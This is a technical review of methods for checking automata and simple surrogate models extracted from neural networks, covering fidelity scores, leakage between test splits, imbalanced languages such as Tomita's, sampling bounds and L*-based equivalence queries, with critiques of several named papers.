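The lemma's version has problems too. It allows rows of $T$ to sum to less than 1, so $T$ can be all zeros, as it is when there are no empty moves. The closure should then leave $p$ unchanged, as the sum in the proposition does, but the lemma's rule turns $p$ into all zeros after one step, so the automaton would reject every string. If empty moves lead from the first state to the second and back again, the repeated multiplication swaps the two probabilities forever, although according to the lemma it settles within $n$ steps.

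Dhayalkar nevertheless reports perfect scores for both results, 1.0000 for the lemma over 500 random seeds and 1.0000 for the proposition over five, with 100 test strings per seed. In the test of the proposition, the network applies the closure "consistent with Lemma 4.6", so the program may never have computed the sum. The test strings had at least two letters, so they never included the empty string. The comparison also used only accept-or-reject decisions, which can hide a large numerical error. When every state accepts, the correct probability is 1 and the formula gives 216, but both are above 0.5 and so count as accepting.

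The next theorem is that every such automaton has a matching network and every such network has a matching automaton. Dhayalkar writes that the set-up for its test (section 6.6) "is identical to Proposition 4.7" and that the results are now "interpreted as establishing bidirectional equivalence". The program again constructs a network from an automaton and compares their decisions. It doesn't extract an automaton from a network, so the 1.0000 in this row is no evidence that every such network has a matching automaton.

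### Where the labels came from

All these calculations use the printed formulas, which the programs may not follow. For the alternating automata, Dhayalkar writes that the correct answers come from "direct symbolic execution" of the automaton according to the definition. If the program that produces these answers combines successors as the definition requires, a network built by the printed formula should disagree with it on some automata. A perfect score would then mean either that the random automata and strings happened not to expose the difference or that the code sets the weights differently. If the program instead moves a set of active states forward and applies the same gates as the network, it has the same error as the network, and the two will always agree.

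It is not possible to tell from the papers alone which of these happened. The same question arises for the probabilistic automata, where the labels depend on the acceptance probability "after applying $\varepsilon$-closure at each step" ($\varepsilon$ denotes an empty move). If one function computes the closure for both the automaton and the network, neither the lemma nor the proposition has been checked independently. Anyone with the code could find out in minutes by running the automaton and the network on the small examples above.

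The proof for nondeterministic automata is valid and needs no experiment to support it, so the experiments there are reasonable as illustrations and checks of the code. But for alternating automata, Dhayalkar writes that the perfect score "empirically confirms" that the network simulates them exactly. If that claim rests on the proof instead, readers have to check the proof, and it fails on a string of one letter. Labels from an independent program that follows the definition recursively from the start state could have exposed the error.

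### Networks that had to learn the automaton

Both papers also include an experiment in which the network starts with random weights and the program copies nothing into them. The network learns from strings that an automaton has labelled "accept" or "reject", without access to the automaton itself. Its score is the share of test strings on which it agrees with the automaton.

| Experiment | Small set-up | Large set-up |
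|---|---|---|
| Alternating, weights copied from the automaton | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Alternating, automaton read back from the weights | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Alternating, trained on labels | 1.0000 | 0.9993 |
| Probabilistic, weights copied from the automaton | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Probabilistic, trained on labels | 1.0000 | 0.9976 |

The only scores below 1 are in the two rows where training could go wrong. A trained network can get stuck, learn a rule that fits only the training strings, or do no better than chance, so a high score in these rows, unlike in the others, is evidence about training.

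However, this result is evidence about task accuracy, not extraction. Dhayalkar concludes that training the alternating networks can "reliably recover the exact underlying automata structure", but the experiment measures only the networks' answers. It does not extract an automaton from the trained weights, and the cut-off used in the round trip may well fail on those weights. Testing the extraction method would mean applying it to these trained networks and comparing each extracted automaton with both the network and the hidden automaton. The faulty Theorem 4.3 also affects the argument that training can succeed, because that argument starts from the claim, based on the theorem, that some setting of the weights simulates the automaton exactly.

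How impressive the scores are also depends on what share of the test strings the automata accept, which neither set of results includes. For the large probabilistic automata, a rough calculation suggests that the split between accepted and rejected strings may be very uneven. If each row of transition probabilities is drawn uniformly from all possible rows, and empty moves are ignored, a string's acceptance probability in a 50-state automaton is typically within about 0.01 of the share of states that accept. If 28 of the 50 states accept, that share is 0.56, so practically every string is above the threshold of 0.5, and a network that accepted everything would score nearly 100%. Dhayalkar chose the accepting states at random, so some seeds may have produced automata like this and others much more balanced ones.

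Some smaller details are also unclear. The small probabilistic set-up draws 1,000 strings of two to ten letters from a two-letter alphabet. Only 2,044 such strings exist, so many test strings would also have appeared in training unless someone removed the repeats. The 0.9976 average doesn't fit the stated test. With 100 test strings for each of five seeds, the average has to be a multiple of 0.002, so either the test set had a different size or the averaging worked differently. For the large alternating networks, the general set-up gives 100,000 training strings, but the description of the training run gives 20,000. These problems make it hard to judge how difficult the test was, though they don't make the trained results worthless.

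### Reporting copied and learned parts separately

Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Tensorized Automata*, also turn alternating automata into tables of 0s and 1s, but they state which of their perfect scores come from copying. They aim to give an agent in a simulated world a task such as "visit a and b, in either order, then c" and to keep track of what remains. A single trained network handles many automata, whereas Dhayalkar builds or trains a separate network for each.

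Their system avoids confusing "and" with "or" by giving each *set* of states that must all accept its own unit, or slot. If several slots are active, the system accepts the string when all the states in at least one of them accept. In the three-state example, the system starts with the set $\{q_0\}$. Because $q_0$ is universal, "a" leads to the single set $\{q_1, q_2\}$, and the system rejects the string because $q_2$ does not accept. If $q_0$ were existential, "a" would lead to two separate sets, $\{q_1\}$ and $\{q_2\}$, and the system would accept the string because $q_1$ accepts.

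The drawback is size, since an automaton with $n$ states can have up to $2^n$ such sets, while Dhayalkar's network has only $n$ units. So few units can't be enough when a network reads from left to right, because $n$ on-off units can be in at most $2^n$ conditions, which makes the network equivalent to a DFA with at most $2^n$ states. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained on automata with no more than eight states, and the smallest DFA equivalent to one of these has 949 states, far more than the 256 conditions of eight on-off units. Their automata can mix "and" and "or" within one transition, which Dhayalkar's can't do without extra states, so this is not a direct counterexample to Theorem 4.3, but it shows how quickly $n$ units become too few.

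In one version of the system, Balakrishnan and colleagues copy the automaton's transition formulas into the tables. In another, a trained component decides which alternatives to include in each formula, but the groups of states joined by "and" and the list of accepting states still come from the input automaton. The system has 16 slots for sets, and a trained score decides which sets to keep if there are more than 16.

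They tested both versions on 308 validation automata with a four-letter alphabet. An automaton passes if the system gives the right answer on all 5,461 strings of up to six letters. The set contains 149 "plain" automata, 119 that combine several tasks with "and" but still fit into 16 slots, and 40 that need more than 16. One form of the learned version works out the transitions between slots from the learned formulas alone, and the other determines them by exact comparison with the input automaton.

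| Automata that pass | Copied formulas | Learned, transitions checked against the automaton | Learned, transitions from the learned formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (149) | 149 | 139–143 | 120–132 |
| Combined, fit into 16 slots (119) | 119 | 114–115 | 95–100 |
| Need more than 16 slots (40) | 5–6 | 4–6 | 2–4 |

The ranges cover networks trained from different random seeds. With copied formulas, every automaton that fits into the slots passes, whatever the seed. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that this agreement "verifies construction and coverage" but does not test the learned ranking. When all the sets fit, the system keeps all of them, so the trained score does not affect the result and an untrained one would pass as well. They also prove that the tables are exact in this case, so the 149 out of 149 result is a check on the code, which is how they report it.

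The most informative counts are the 139, 141 and 143 plain automata that passed with the three learned networks, because a bad choice of formulas would have lowered them. Even these counts are helped by the answer, since the exact comparison can repair transitions that the learned formulas get wrong. Without that comparison, between 120 and 132 pass. Other details of training also differ between the two forms, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. It kept three trained networks fixed and changed only how the transitions were calculated, and the number of combined automata that passed rose from 98–100 to 105–107.

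Copying is no longer enough for automata that need more than 16 slots. Only 5 or 6 of the 40 pass, about as many as with learned formulas, so the main obstacle for these automata is the number of slots rather than what the network has learned.

They also combined pairs of automata that the network had not seen in training and checked the result on strings of every length, not just those of up to six letters. When the combination was sure to fit into 16 slots, copied formulas gave the right language for all 30 pairs joined by "and" and all 30 joined by "or". Learned formulas with checked transitions gave the right language for 25 of the "and" pairs and 29 of the "or" pairs. For 30 "and" pairs that might not fit, each version was right for only 6.

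Because the learned version can fail, the researchers could investigate its failures. In one network whose transitions came from the learned formulas, they traced 27 plain automata on which the system sometimes ruled out a string that could still have been accepted. For ten of them, no slot was active before the first letter, because the trained component had mishandled the automaton's initial formula. For another five, the system lost one of the alternatives partway through a string. The version with copied formulas takes them directly from the automaton, so its perfect score could not have revealed either fault.

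## Agreement on held-out inputs

The usual test that an extraction can fail compares the extracted model with its source network on inputs not used to build it. Researchers first train the network and fix its weights, so that there is a single function to imitate. They split a collection of inputs into two parts and run the network on the first. They build the extracted model from the network's answers, and sometimes its internal states, and settle every choice at this stage, such as how many states the extracted model may have. Then they freeze the extracted model, run it and the network on the second part, and count how often the two give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the task.

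Holding out strings for testing guards against models like the tree that stores one answer per string. The tree has no stored answers for new strings, and if the network's answers were coin flips, no method could guess more than about 50% of them correctly.

### How the two parts can overlap

A lookup table can still do well if the same strings appear in both parts of the split. Suppose someone draws 1,000 strings to build a model of the parity network and more strings to test it, each time picking a random length from 1 to 10 and then random symbols. There are only two strings of length 1 and four of length 2, so short strings recur often. About 69% of the test strings will already be among the first 1,000. A table that stores the network's answers to those 1,000 and rejects everything else gets the repeats and about half of the rest right, for a fidelity of about 84%. Removing duplicates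 before the split prevents this, as does testing only on lengths that the builder never used.

Inputs that are merely similar can cause the same problem. Proteins, for example, come in families with nearly the same sequence. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for extraction methods that included a protein dataset. The split kept groups of sequences that were at least 40% identical together, so that the test set did not contain close relatives of the training proteins.

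Test data can also leak into the extracted model through the network's internal states. Wang and colleagues recorded their networks' states while the networks processed the test strings. They grouped these states into clusters, made each cluster a state of the automaton, and took the most frequent transitions between clusters as its transitions. They did not use the correct answers to find the clusters, but they scored the automaton on the same strings they had used to build it. They also tested it on separate strings of length 200, which avoids the problem.

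### What a perfect score on a sample rules out

Suppose the two models disagree on a share $d$ of all inputs. The probability that $n$ independent random draws reveal no disagreement is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest $d$ that is still compatible with a perfect score at the usual 95% confidence:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 strings without a disagreement, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 strings. A single disagreement in 100 strings raises the bound from 3% to about 4.7%.

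The bound holds only for the distribution the strings were drawn from. For the DFA that stops counting after ten symbols, testing 1,000 random strings up to length 10 gives a bound of 0.3%. That bound is correct for those lengths but does not apply to strings of length 20, where the DFA is wrong half the time.

The bound also assumes that only one model was tested. Suppose 20 extracted models each disagree with the network on a different 3% of all strings. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 test strings, but the chance that at least one of them gets one is 62%. Someone who tests all 20 and publishes the best will therefore often report 100% agreement for a model that disagrees on 3% of strings. For the best of $m$ models, a safe bound is $\ln(m/0.05)/n$, which is about 6% here instead of 3%.

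TAYSIR, the 2023 contest, limited this by scoring extracted models on a test set that entrants never saw. Entrants received trained networks and the data used for validation during training, and they submitted their extracted models as programs for the organisers to run. According to TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023), the error score for networks that accept or reject was the share of test strings on which the extracted model's output differed from the network's, so it measured fidelity. Entrants could submit up to 20 models a day and 1,000 per track, and they saw the score after each one, so even a hidden test set could influence which model a team kept. Seven teams submitted more than 700 models between them.

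This matters less when the test set is large. With 10,000 test strings, a perfect score for the best of 1,000 models still implies a disagreement rate of at most 0.1%. That calculation assumes the team fixes all its models in advance. A team that adjusts each model after seeing the last score can fit the test set more closely, so a second hidden set, used only once, is safer.

Eyraud and colleagues also left out networks on which their own simple extraction method already scored as high as possible, because only size and speed would have separated the entries on those. Fidelity counted for half of the overall ranking, and memory use and computing time for a quarter each, so the top entry was not necessarily the most faithful. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023) outlines the winning method, which treats the networks as black boxes and relies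 on testing them.

### When nearly every answer is the same

Much of the work on extracting automata uses seven small languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. Each is a set of binary strings, and the smallest automata that recognise them have only a handful of states. They differ greatly in how many strings they accept. There are 65,535 binary strings of length 0 to 15, and counting the accepted ones gives the following:

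| Language | Strings it accepts | Number accepted | Fidelity of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s, written 1* | 16 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 8 | 99.99% |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s directly before an odd run of 0s | 12,436 | 81.0% |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 23,248 | 64.5% |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 10,923 | 83.3% |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 21,845 | 66.7% |
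| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 2,516 | 96.2% |

The last column assumes a source network that has learned the language perfectly.

Suppose a network has learned language 1, and the extraction produces an automaton that rejects everything. The language contains one string of each length, including the empty one. The automaton is wrong on these 16 strings and right on the other 65,519, so its fidelity is 99.98%. On 1,000 strings drawn uniformly, it gets a perfect score with probability

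$$\left(1 - \frac{16}{65{,}535}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.78.$$

After such a score, the bound from the previous section correctly puts the disagreement rate below 0.3%; the actual rate is 0.024%. But the few strings on which the network and the automaton disagree are the only ones the network has learned to accept, and the automaton rejects all of them. A computer could check all 65,535 strings here, but for longer strings it has to sample.

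Reporting the fidelity of the most common answer next to that of the extracted model exposes the failure, because both are 99.98%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* turns this comparison into a single number. If $D$ is the average squared difference from the network's output, the skill of an extracted model relative to a simple reference is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{extracted model})}{D(\text{reference})}.$$

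An extracted model has a skill of 1 if it agrees exactly with the network, 0 if it does only as well as the reference, and a negative skill if it does worse. With "always reject" as the reference, the automaton that rejects everything has a skill of 0.

One can also score the automaton separately on the strings that the network accepts and those it rejects. It then gets 0% on accepted strings and 100% on rejected ones, for an average of 50%. The statistical bound also applies to each group. If the automaton agrees with the network on 100 random strings that the network accepts, the disagreement rate on accepted strings is below 3%, however rare such strings are.

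The choice of rejected strings for the test also matters. An automaton that checks only whether the first five symbols are 1s would wrongly accept about 3% of random strings of length 15, but two thirds of strings made of fourteen 1s and a single 0 in a random place.

### Longer strings

Longer strings expose an automaton that loses count, but they can worsen the imbalance between accepted and rejected strings. Language 4 contains 32% of strings of length 15, 0.03% of those of length 100, and about six in 100 million of those of length 200. A random sample of 100,000 strings of length 200 will almost certainly contain none from the language.

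Wang and colleagues encountered this in one of the larger studies of extraction from recurrent networks. They trained networks with only nine units on languages 3 and 4, and both reached 100% accuracy on test strings of length 3 to 15. The automata extracted from them were wrong, with 93% and 98% accuracy on the same strings. Because the networks made no mistakes on those strings, these figures also measure the automata's fidelity. The researchers then tested on sets of 100,000 strings, with lengths from 20 to 200, that roughly preserved the natural proportions of accepted and rejected strings. As the strings got longer, the networks made more mistakes and the automata made fewer, until the automata were more accurate than the networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer test sets consist mostly of strings that should be rejected, and that even the faulty automata reject most of these.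 The automata's rising accuracy is therefore not evidence that they had captured the language, let alone the networks' behavior.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues extracted 130 automata per language, using thirteen different numbers of clusters for each of ten networks. They reported the results for all 130, not just the best, which avoids the selection problem described above. The share of automata with a perfect test score averaged 75% and ranged from 50% on language 3 to 100% on language 1. But language 1 contains only thirteen strings of length 3 to 15, which the training and test sets had to share, so its automata were tested on very few different accepted strings.

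The long-string results also show that an extracted automaton can match the language without matching the network. After 70 passes through the training data for language 4, the network scored 1.0 on short strings and 0.008 on strings of length 200. The automaton extracted from it scored 1.0 on the long strings. If the automaton labelled every long string correctly, the network would also score 0.008 against the automaton, so the automaton describes the network poorly on these strings. It recovered a rule that the network followed on short strings but not on long ones. Wang and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one for someone who wants the rule, but an auditor who used the automaton to predict the network's output on long strings would be badly misled.

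The scores in the table fit the F1 score, although the table labels them classification errors and the text treats them as accuracy, and they fit neither. F1 combines the share of accepted strings that belong to the language with the share of the language's strings that the model accepts. An automaton that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.67 if half the test strings belong to the language, as in language 5 at length 200, and 0.50 if a third do, as in language 6 at the same length. The automata extracted early in training for these two languages have the same scores. F1 gives no credit for correct rejections, so the automaton that rejects everything would score 0 on language 1.

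### Seven perfect scores

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a fidelity of 100 on all seven Tomita languages and on seven variants that replace the symbol 1 with numbers from 0 to 10 and the symbol 0 with negative numbers down to −10. These results replace those in an earlier workshop version because the researchers corrected errors in the code that merges states and in the training of the networks.

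The printed definition of fidelity does not match the tables. For a network $R$ and an automaton $A$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |R(x_i) - A(x_i)|.$$

The outputs are 0 or 1, so each term is 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree. The sum therefore counts disagreements, and a value of 100 would mean 100 of them. But the tables also list zero strings that the automaton accepted and the network rejected, and zero of the opposite kind, so the 100 must be a percentage of agreements. The formula probably just contains a slip, but readers have to infer what the researchers measured.

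The result for language 6 is harder to explain. The network's accuracy was 99.89%, and the extracted automaton had three states and a fidelity of 100%. Three states are just enough to recognise language 6 perfectly, but a perfect automaton would disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong, so its fidelity on the same strings would be 99.89%. Either the automaton reproduced the network's rare mistakes, which seems unlikely with so few states, or the researchers measured accuracy and fidelity on different strings.

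The paper doesn't describe a split between the strings used to build the automata and those used to score them, or give the number of test strings. If the two sets were the same, part of the result follows from the method. The algorithm starts from a tree of recorded runs and merges states whose recorded network states are similar. Merging preserves every recorded path and keeps the end state of every accepted path accepting, so the automaton can't reject a recorded string that the network accepted. The test could then have caught only the opposite error, where the automaton accepts a string that the network rejected. This can happen because a merge can create a second path for the same string.

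### A rule against a simpler rule

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner design on much larger networks. The source networks are 0.8-billion-parameter language models, each fine-tuned to sort texts into categories such as spam or toxic. J-Miner translates a model's internal activations into words from the model's vocabulary. For example, the variable for "bad" is on if "bad" is among the top-scoring words somewhere in the middle or later layers. In over 90% of cases where a variable is on, the text doesn't contain the word. The method picks the 16 variables that best separate the classifier's two answers and fits a weighted sum of them to predict the answer.

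All of this happens on one part of the data. Gao and colleagues then freeze the variables and weights and score the rule on a separate part. For comparison, they build a second rule in the same way from the same number of variables, except that each variable records whether a word literally occurs in the text. The fidelities on the six tasks with two categories are:

| Task | Most common answer | Rule from words in the text | J-Miner rule |
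|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

Spam has the highest final score, but the middle columns show that access to the classifier's internals adds only six points, because a rule that checks for 16 words already imitates the classifier on 92.3% of messages. The gain on toxicity is nearly 30 points, though the final score is lower. The sarcasm rule matches only 75.0% of its classifier's decisions.

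Fidelity on ordinary inputs is also weak evidence of imitation when the source network is accurate, because two models that are usually right will usually agree even if neither imitates the other. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at the 281 test inputs on which the classifier was wrong. A model that always gives the correct answer would agree with the classifier on none of them. The J-Miner rule made the same mistake as the classifier on 66.2% of these inputs, and the rule from literal words did so on 50.9%, about what coin flips would give.

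Gao and colleagues also refitted the weights to the correct answers while keeping the same 16 variables. Average fidelity hardly changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the refitted rule still shared 63.7% of the classifier's mistakes, or about 179 of 281, compared with 186 for the original rule. Learning the weights from the classifier's answers therefore accounts for only about seven shared mistakes. Most of the resemblance must come from the variables, which Gao and colleagues had chosen using the classifier's answers and which both rules take from its activations. This is reasonable evidence that the variables carry information specific to this classifier, but weaker evidence for the particular weights, which a reader might take as a description of how the classifier weighs its evidence.

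### Traces that contain only what happened

Language models that act as agents leave traces, which are records of steps such as "search", "edit" and "run". In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn these traces into automata. They build a tree of all recorded traces and merge all states that the same action leads to, so the automaton's state depends only on the last action. The automaton can replay a new trace if every pair of neighbouring actions in it also appears in the recorded traces. The score, replay fitness, is the share of a trace's steps that the automaton can follow before it gets stuck.

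Merging only adds paths, so the merged automaton gets a perfect score on the traces used to build it, although a final step that removes most transitions that occurred only once can lower the score slightly. Cho and colleagues therefore used 80% of the traces to build the automata and 20% to test them, on twelve datasets. A comparison with RPNI, an older state-merging algorithm, shows why the split matters. RPNI needs examples of impossible traces to decide which states it may merge, and without them it returned little more than the original tree. For a telecom customer-service agent, RPNI's automaton had 63,897 states and could follow new traces only about halfway on average, with a fitness of 0.491. The automaton of Cho and colleagues had 43 states and a fitness of 1.000.

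Another older algorithm, EDSM, also scored 1.000 on these traces. Without negative examples, it had merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence of actions. Because the test set contains only things the agent did, this automaton gets a perfect score without describing the agent at all. Language 1 had the reverse problem, since random strings almost never belong to it and an automaton that rejects everything looks good.

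The test therefore needs traces that a good automaton should reject. Cho and colleagues generated random sequences and shuffled real ones. On the datasets they checked, their automata rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When they deleted one step from a real telecom trace, the automaton rejected the result in 61% of cases. The right figure is unclear because nobody knows whether the agent might sometimes skip that step.

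Some of the held-out traces may also be less new than they seem. The telecom, airline and retail datasets contain traces of four language models working on identical tasks, and the researchers split them by trace, so a task in the test set will often also appear in the training set, attempted by the same model or another. Splitting by task would show how well the automata perform on tasks absent from the training set.

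Cho and colleagues also report that one automaton, built from the traces of all four models, replays each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape behaviour more than the choice of model does. However, the combined automaton contains the transitions from every model's training traces, so it would do well on all four even if the models behaved quite differently. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's. The average fitness was then 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models' behaviour does overlap heavily, but not completely.

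### Where the disagreements fall

An overall score is an average over regions of the input space, weighted by how many test inputs fall in each. With the regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$,

$$D = \sum_{k} P(A_k)\, D_k,$$

where $P(A_k)$ is the share of test inputs in region $A_k$ and $D_k$ is the average disagreement there. A region with few test inputs hardly affects the total, even if it is the one that people care about.

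*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* demonstrates this with a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. The paper fits a simple surrogate around each of 50 target points where the network is almost undecided, as explanation methods such as LIME do. Each surrogate is trained on 3,000 random points scattered around its target and tested on 4,500 new ones. The test set is large and has no leakage, but only 4.3% of its points lie within 0.3 of the target. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 overall and 0.109 within that distance. Compared with a reference that always predicts the network's average probability, the skill was 0.742 overall and 0.258 within that distance. The surrogates were less accurate near the target, where they are supposed to explain the network's decision.

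In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, the network and its linear surrogate both learned only from the middle 80% of incomes, and fidelity fell to 0.289 on the poorest tenth of homes. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network being strongly nonlinear there. That may be so, but fidelity in this experiment is an $R^2$, which divides the squared disagreement by the variance of the network's predictions. It can therefore also fall because the predictions for poor areas vary little, and Eshbaugh does not report the disagreement and the variance separately.

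On the richest tenth, fidelity was about 0.65, nearly the same as in the middle range. The surrogate predicted house values less accurately than the network in the middle range, with a typical error of 0.72 against 0.52, but more accurately on the richest tenth, with 0.84 against 0.93. On the richest tenth, the network had to extrapolate beyond its training data and did so badly, and some of the surrogate's departures from it happened to be improvements. Even within a single experiment, then, a surrogate can be more or less accurate than its source at nearly the same fidelity.

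High fidelity also doesn't show how the model works. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict J-Miner's 16 variables directly from the text, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. When they added the classifier's final answers to the training signal, average fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the predicted variables matched the classifier's actual ones less well, with all 16 correct for only 17.1% of inputs. The 93.3% fidelity was higher than the 88.8% that the same rule achieved with the true variables, because the errors tended to push the rule towards the classifier's answer.

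Surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can also give different explanations. Another experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* used surrogates to explain a model's income predictions for 250 people in a census dataset. Shuffling the features in the sample used for fitting changed the surrogate's top-ranked feature for 20.4% of the people, while drawing a new sample alone changed it for 8.0%. The average squared disagreement on held-out people was 0.0066 with shuffling and 0.0064 without it, so held-out agreement gives almost no reason to prefer one of these surrogates to the other.

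## Searching for counterexamples and proving equivalence

Random testing reveals a disagreement between the extracted model and the network only if the sample happens to include a string on which they differ. A tester can also search deliberately for such strings and, for some restricted models, prove that none exist.

### Building an automaton from the network's answers

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a DFA from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An *equivalence query* presents a complete DFA, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. If the teacher is a neural network, answering a membership query just means running the network on the string.

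Suppose a network has learned Tomita's language 5, so it accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. L* keeps a table with rows for several string beginnings and columns for several endings. Each cell records whether the network accepts the beginning followed by the ending. Beginnings with identical rows share a state until an added ending gives them different entries.

At first, the only ending in the table is the empty string. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 0, so these two beginnings get separate states. It also rejects 1, so 1 shares a state with 0. It accepts 00 and rejects 01, which determines the remaining transitions, and L* proposes a DFA with two states. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, say 11, which the network accepts and the DFA rejects. L* then adds the ending 1 to the table. Since the network rejects 01 but accepts 11,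 the beginnings 0 and 1 now need separate states, and L* proposes a DFA with three states.

This DFA wrongly accepts 010. After that counterexample, L* adds the ending 0, which separates 0 from 01, because the network accepts 00 and rejects 010. The table now has four different rows:

| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | Followed by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
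| 0 | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject |

The four-state DFA built from this table is correct. L* needed three equivalence queries and the network's outputs for only 19 different strings. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) works through the same language with the letters a and b.

As Weiss and colleagues point out, every state in such a DFA is justified by concrete inputs, because L* separates two states only when the network's outputs differ. But the DFA agrees with the network on the 19 strings because L* built it from them, so only the equivalence query tests the DFA.

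*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a computer-checked proof that the algorithm works, separates the assumption that the teacher's counterexamples are genuine from the assumption that it confirms only correct DFAs. With a network as teacher, the first is easy to satisfy, since anyone can run the network and the DFA on a proposed counterexample, but the second is hard.

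### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

To compare two DFAs with $m$ and $n$ states, a program can follow both at once and record which pairs of states they reach. There are at most $mn$ pairs, so the comparison always finishes. A recurrent network's state, however, is a vector of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud note in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that equivalence between such a network and a DFA is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. On a real computer the number of states is finite, but a vector of 100 numbers with 32 bits each still has $2^{3200}$ possible values.

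A common substitute is to compare the DFA with the network on random strings and confirm it if they agree on all of them. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives Angluin's sample size for the $i$-th equivalence query:

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right) \right\rceil$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest tolerable share of disagreement, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of confirming a DFA whose disagreement exceeds $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first query takes 369 strings, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

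The formula extends the $3/n$ bound to a run in which L* proposes several DFAs. If a DFA disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of strings, the probability that it agrees with the network on $q$ random strings is at most $e^{-\varepsilon q}$. The formula keeps this probability below $\delta/2$ for the first query, $\delta/4$ for the second and so on, so the probabilities add up to no more than $\delta$. The final DFA is then *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that, with 95% confidence in this example, it disagrees with the network on at most 1% of strings drawn from the same distribution.

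Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use a PAC test that tolerates some disagreements. Their automata read sequences of numbers, such as daily prices, and have registers that store a value for comparison with later ones. An automaton passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 new sequences. The sample size comes from

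$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil,$$

where $\gamma$ is the allowed gap between the required agreement on the sample, 95%, and the guaranteed agreement on the whole distribution. With $\gamma = \delta = 0.05$, a pass implies at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence.

That confidence applies to a single round, and the procedure may run ten, revising the automaton each time. Adding up the risks, as Hong and colleagues do in general form, would reduce the confidence to 50%. But the formula is very cautious. Under a sharper standard bound, an automaton that disagrees on 10% of sequences has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing a round, so the risk over ten rounds stays below 1 in 2,000.

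The procedure accepted 38 automata in 190 runs, which covered 19 tasks, two kinds of network and five ways of measuring small changes. These automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the validation sequences, with a median of 99.6%. The minimum is not very informative, because the acceptance rule required 95% agreement.

Hong and colleagues also took the sequences on which the two models agreed and searched for small changes that would alter the automaton's answer. They found 1,837 changes that altered the automaton's answer but not the network's. Each is a counterexample to the automaton as a description of the network, and the procedure used them to revise the automaton. Another 142 runs of the search ended because the network's answer changed too, which meant that the network was sensitive to small changes. Ten runs were inconclusive.

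### Using the network's states to guide the search

Sampling is slow to find disagreements when two models differ only on rare strings. Weiss and colleagues instead look for them by exploring the network's states. Their 2018 conference paper was, to their knowledge, the first to use a trained recurrent network as the teacher for exact learning.

They divide the space of possible state vectors into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. At the start, one region covers the whole space. A program follows the rough automaton and the DFA from L* in parallel. When the two conflict on a string, the program runs the network on it to find out which is wrong. If the DFA is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits a region. The search ends when the program finds no more conflicts.

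Every counterexample is genuine, but the end of the search does not prove equivalence, because the regions may still be too coarse. In one experiment, the search accepted a two-state DFA for a network trained on a language that needs five states. The average agreement for the three networks in that group was about 93% on strings of length 10. If the other two DFAs agreed almost perfectly with their networks, this one agreed with its network on only about 79% of these strings.

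Weiss and colleagues compared the search with random sampling on networks trained to recognise strings of letters and parentheses with balanced parentheses. The networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. For one network, the search found ten counterexamples, each in less than 11 seconds, and the resulting DFA handled parentheses nested up to eight deep. Random sampling found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the resulting DFA handled nesting up to two deep. The first DFA agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, and the second on 87.12%. One of the ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

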